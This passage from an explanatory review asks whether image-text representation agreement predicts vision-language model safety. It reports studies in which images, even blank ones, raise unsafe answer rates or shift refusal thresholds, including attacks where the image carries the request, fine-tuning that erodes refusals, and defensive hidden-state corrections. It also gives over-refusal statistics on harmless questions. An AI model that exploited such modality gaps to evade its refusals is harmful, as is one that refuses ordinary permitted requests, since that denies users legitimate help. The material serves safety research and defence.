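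The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent answers across repeated tries and all four variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest result, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Among all 18 models, the difference between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

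Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The 73% is a share of the errors, not the rate at which models misperceive images, so it depends on how many image questions the exam contains. The exam also concentrates on known weak points, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong.

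Models have more room to improve on harder perception tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, from reading text to visual tracking, all chosen to be easy for people, and reports consistent weaknesses in current models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive judgements about scenes, such as which way something faces or whether an object would fit. It collected 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks, which is about two thirds of all first attempts if every model tried every task.

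The study attributed 53% of these failures to errors in perception, 41% to errors in inferring something the picture implies but does not show, and only 5% to errors in abstract reasoning. The two most common specific causes were missing the decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). Better agreement might reduce misidentification, since that error concerns what things are. A missed cue is more like the chicken's third leg, a detail that hardly changes which images and captions are neighbours.

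Mutual k-NN, CKA and MIR all require a model's internal vectors, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release for their strongest systems. Outside researchers therefore cannot tell whether these models' better perception came with higher agreement between image and text representations, or resulted from more training data and better use of the same image tokens.

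## High agreement as evidence that a model behaves safely

A vision-language model inherits its refusals from its language model, which learned from text to refuse dangerous requests. If image tokens land where the matching words would, the language model should process a dangerous picture much as it processes a dangerous sentence, and refuse. On this reasoning, high agreement would be evidence of safe behaviour as well as of good vision.

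Inferring safe behaviour from high agreement assumes that adding an image leaves the language model's refusals intact, that connecting it to the vision encoder does not erase them, and that harm in a picture resembles harm in a sentence. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), reviewing earlier attacks and defences, concludes that safety measures in one modality do not automatically extend to the other. Researchers test this by measuring the unsafe rate, or attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the refusal rate, which is the share of requests that the model declines. A high refusal rate on harmless requests is also a fault.

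### The same request with and without an image

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, sent three models 1,110 harmful requests, each with a harmless image that the model did not need for its answer. They repeated the requests with a blank image, with a caption instead of an image, and with the request alone. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage it judged unsafe.

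| Model | Original image | Blank image | Caption, no image | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 38.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 52.4 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

An image and its caption convey roughly the same content, yet the smaller LLaVA model gave unsafe responses 11 times as often with the image. A blank image raised the unsafe rate about as much as the real one, so the presence of an image mattered more than what it showed. The effect was smaller on a second set of requests, where the same model's unsafe rate rose from 12.7% without an image to 21.5% with one.

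Newer models refuse plainly harmful requests more reliably. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models, on 472 such requests. The models refused 79% to 99.6% of the requests when given text alone and 68% to 99.5% when a harmful image was added. The largest fall was 14 points, and some models refused more often with the image. When the request was neutral and only a photograph showed the harm, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%. When the image contained the harmful content as writing, they ranged from 62% to 100%. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image".

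Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, call that conclusion incorrect. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, which gives 22 settings. The requests were 655 harmful ones and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. With H as the share of harmful requests refused and F as the share of harmless requests refused, they computed a threshold

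c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28). A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything. The difference z(H) − z(F) measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request.

Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones. Its refusal threshold fell from about −0.5 to −1.2, and it got slightly worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have made the model look safer. The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Neutral text of the same length didn't reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the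 comparison was possible.

The two studies conflict less than their wording suggests. Both tested Qwen3-VL-8B on harmful requests, and a blank image raised its refusal rate from 97.0% to 98.5% in one study and from 96.9% to 98.5% in the other. The model's refusal rate rose much more on harmless requests, from 50.3% to 77.6%. Li, Zhang and colleagues had selected requests that models reliably refuse as text, so a shift in the refusal threshold would change few responses. But some models outside their sample became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. For MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off, the refusal rate fell from 93.9% to 69.6%.

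An agreement score cannot capture any of this, because a blank image has no caption to agree with.

### How an image moves the hidden states

Liu, Shang and colleagues traced the lost refusals to the language model's hidden states. They plotted the last layer's vector at the final input token for each kind of input. Inputs with an image formed one cluster, whatever the image showed, and text-only inputs formed another. They argue that safety training shaped the model's behaviour in the text region but does not extend to the region containing inputs with images.

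Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, examined how the shift that an image causes in a model's hidden states affects the difference between safe and unsafe requests. They made a text version of each image request by replacing the image with a caption, then trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 90% on text and about 65% on inputs with images. Classifiers trained on text labelled about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe, which means the images had pushed the hidden states towards the region of harmless requests.

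The shift's cosine similarity with the direction from unsafe to safe text was above 0.7 for unsafe requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. This comparison groups requests by outcome, so it cannot show whether the shift affects the model's response or the reverse.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested causes by intervening inside two models. MiMo-VL-7B refused 93.9% of harmful requests given as text and 67.9% when a blank image was added. When they blocked every position after the image from attending to the image tokens, refusal rose to 96.0%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they computed the average change that a blank image makes to the hidden state at the last input token. Adding this change to the hidden state for 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it for the same requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of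 equal size had no clear effect.

The shift therefore affects refusal, but it makes refusal more likely in Qwen3-VL-8B and less likely in LLaVA-1.5, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to safety unless one also knows its direction.

### Restoring refusals by correcting the shift

If the shift causes the failures, undoing it should bring the refusals back. In several models it does, and this is the strongest evidence for treating the separation between image and text inputs as a safety problem. Liu, Shang and colleagues corrected the hidden state h of an input with an image by

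h* = h + α (h_text − h_blank)

where h_text is the state for the request alone, h_blank is the state for the request with a meaningless image, and α sets the strength. With a separate correction for each request, the unsafe rate with the original images fell from 61.5% to 3.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 57.1% to 1.5% for ShareGPT4V. The LLaVA model's scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 2 points each.

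Zou and colleagues remove less. Let m be the change in the hidden state when the image replaces its caption, and let s be the direction from unsafe to safe text. They subtract only the part of m that lies along s:

h* = h − [(m · s) / ‖s‖²] s

If the shift m is (3, 4) and s is (2, 0), the correction subtracts (3, 0), the component along s, and leaves (0, 4), the part of the shift unrelated to safety. LLaVA-1.5-7B was tested on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in 13 areas, with every answer that lacked a standard refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. Before the correction, the attack success rate was 49.2% for text, 45.4% for generated pictures on the same topics, and 69.3% for images that carried the harmful content. The correction lowered the rate for images carrying the harmful content to 39.7% and left the model's score on the benchmark MME unchanged.

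*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared such corrections on five models at three layers each, using only requests that the model refuses as text. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of these requests when they came with an image, 61.9% after the average image shift was subtracted, and 15.9% after a random direction of the same size was subtracted. Subtracting the image shift did better than the random control in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer. No correction was best for every model, and the direction from one model didn't work in the only other model with vectors of the same width.

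How much safety the correction could recover depends on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues first counted answers that began with a refusal phrase, and found that the models refused 11% to 32% of requests with an image. When a language model judged the same answers and also counted evasive ones as refusals, the range was 81% to 95%. With this second count, the average gain from the correction fell from 41 percentage points to 8.

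The corrections show that the language model can still refuse after a vision encoder is attached, and that in some models an image suppresses this ability. They do not show that better agreement between images and captions would restore it. Liu, Shang and colleagues built their correction from a meaningless image, so it contains no information about what any picture shows. The shift an image causes in the hidden state is also largely the same for all images. In the audit, harmless and harmful images moved the hidden state in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.75 to 0.99). Linear CKA ignores a constant shift of all vectors, so it would not detect such a change.

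### Narrowing the gap during training

MIR measures the gap between image and text tokens and responds to a shared shift, so it has the most plausible link to safety of the scores. *VLM-Guard* (2025) treats the modality gap as a safety problem and reports in its limitations section that the effect appears with normal images as well as blank ones.

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) correlated MIR with the unsafe rate on 750 harmful requests with matching web images. Across finished models, the Pearson correlation was 0.71, so models with a higher MIR, meaning a wider modality gap, tended to give more unsafe answers. MIR measured after connector training had a correlation of 0.78 with the finished model's unsafe rate.

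The paper reports comparing only five models and names four of them, two of which are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. With five models, the usual 95% confidence interval for an r of 0.71 runs from −0.46 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with a strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a moderate negative one.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Yang, Stice and colleagues added a term to connector training that penalises distance between image and text tokens:

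loss = caption loss + α × (1/mn) Σ ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

The sum covers all m image tokens vₐ and all n text tokens t_b of an image-caption pair. The table gives unsafe rates (%) for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The text-only column is for Vicuna, LLaVA's language model.

| Test | Text only | Standard training | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with web images | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Harmful requests with generated images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
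| FigStep, where the image carries the request | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

Narrowing the gap recovered 5.6 of the 38 points that separate the standard model from its language model, and almost none of the loss on FigStep. The average rate fell further in ShareGPT4V, from 39.5% to 30.6%. MoCa, the module that lowered MIR in earlier experiments, cut the rate on web images by 17.5 points but changed the rates on the other six tests by at most 2.5 points, up or down. So a narrower gap helps with some harmful inputs but has little effect on others.

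Like MIR, the added term does not reward matching content. For a given caption, it is smallest when every image token equals the average text token, whatever the picture shows. The caption loss discourages this, and average performance on ten ordinary benchmarks fell only from 49.6 to 48.5. Still, the safety gain may come partly from image tokens interfering less with the text rather than matching it better.

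### Refusals lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the input has no image. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, started from LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a language model with extensive safety training. They ran safety filters over LLaVA's two training sets, removed every flagged example, and trained on the rest. They also tried adding VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images, either during the instruction-tuning stage or after it.

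The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on text and image tests, and the percentage of questions refused on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. SIUO, an image test from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), pairs images and text that are harmless separately but unsafe together.

| Version | Text tests | Image tests, average | SIUO | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
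| Language model before training on images | 10.4 | – | – | 68.0 |
| After training on filtered data | 54.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 19.6 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 39.5 | 21.2 |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 73.2 |

The text tests contain no images, so a gap between image and text tokens cannot explain the rise from 10.4% to 54.4%. The training had changed the language model itself. Lee and colleagues found large changes in layers that earlier research had linked to safety, while the model's general language skills stayed about the same. This loss of safety does not occur in every model. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also went through instruction training, responded unsafely to only 1.9% of the text requests used by Liu, Shang and colleagues.

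The three trained versions started from the same language model and differed in their safety examples. An agreement score computed before the vision encoder and language model were joined would again be the same for all three, although their rates of harmful answers on image tests range from 0.7% to 96.2%. The safest version also refused nearly three quarters of the harmless questions, so a developer needs both the harmful-answer rate and the refusal rate to judge it.

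### Harmless image, harmless request, unsafe together

Some hazards arise only when an image and a text are combined. A photograph of a red traffic light is harmless, and so is the question "Can I cross now?", but the answer "yes" is dangerous. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts safety tests by whether the image, the text, both or neither is unsafe alone. Tests where neither is unsafe alone are the hardest to build, because test makers have to rule out harm in each part. For the benchmark MMSafeAware, described in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025), three annotators judged the image alone, the text alone and then the two together, and the team dropped the 4.7% of pairs that failed this check.

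These cases directly test whether high agreement shows that a model behaves safely, because they contain no harmful sentence to trigger refusals learned on harmful sentences. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on 60 pairs of images. The two images in a pair share a request and differ in one edited region, for example a traffic light that changes to red. The edit covers a median of 2.65% of the picture. The models judged whether each combination of image and request was safe, and separately answered a question about the edit, such as whether the light is red.

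The three models each answered the question about the edit correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but gave the right safety verdict for both in only 15 to 28. They called an unsafe image safe 78 times in total, and in 61 of those cases the model had identified the hazard correctly. In 54 of the 61 it was also right about the safe version, so always answering "yes" does not explain the result.

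The evidence supports part of this inference. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also built 57 pairs that share an image and differ in one word of the request, and found that a single direction in the hidden state controls the verdict for both kinds of pair. The direction computed from image pairs has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the one from text pairs, and adding either direction changes verdicts on the other kind of pair. When a visual hazard reaches this stage, the language model handles it much as it handles a hazard in words.

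The missed hazards get lost before that stage, between the image tokens and the text tokens that follow them. Tokens for the edited region registered the hazard as strongly in the missed cases as in the correctly judged ones. But the text tokens after the image, which pass the information on to the answer, moved only 9% to 20% as far as in correctly judged pairs when the question was about safety, compared with 75% to 85% when it was about the edit. Strengthening the attention from these text tokens to selected image tokens recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while the best of the other methods tested recovered 18. A score computed on the image tokens could not have revealed the problem, because those tokens did register the hazard.

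The experiments cover yes-or-no verdicts from open models, and a model that gives the wrong verdict might still add a warning in a longer answer.

### What the scores leave out

The formulas for agreement have no term for intent, harm or refusal. Two models can share every hidden state and differ only in the output vectors that turn the last state into words. One could then refuse a request that the other answers, even though both have the same mutual k-NN, CKA and MIR scores.

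Representing an image accurately does not make a model more likely to respond safely. A model needs to recognise a weapon in a photograph to refuse a dangerous request about it, but the same recognition would make a harmful answer more accurate. An agreement score based on nearest neighbours could also miss details that matter for safety. Changing a traffic light from green to red would hardly change a photograph's neighbours, yet it changes the safe answer to "Can I drive on?" from "yes" to "no".

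An average can also hide rare unsafe inputs. If one image in 100,000 leads to an unsafe answer, a test set of 1,024 images has about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, that image's own neighbours could change mutual k-NN by at most 0.001. People who want harmful answers search for such inputs deliberately, so their rarity in a random sample offers little protection. Averages over safety tests can mislead in the same way. The version of Lee and colleagues' model with safety examples mixed in averaged 3.1% harmful answers on image tests, but 39.5% on SIUO.

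An agreement score doesn't measure safety, but it could still predict it if the encoders that agree best with language models also happened to give safer models. No published study appears to have tested this across a large set of models, and the closest evidence is the correlation from five models. The 210 models that Yang, Tang and colleagues trained to evaluate RAVEL would suit such a test, but the 11 benchmarks they used cover question answering, reasoning, reading text, captioning and hallucination, not refusal. They state that their results "should not be interpreted as guarantees of fairness or safety", and they recommend evaluating the selected models separately before high-stakes use.
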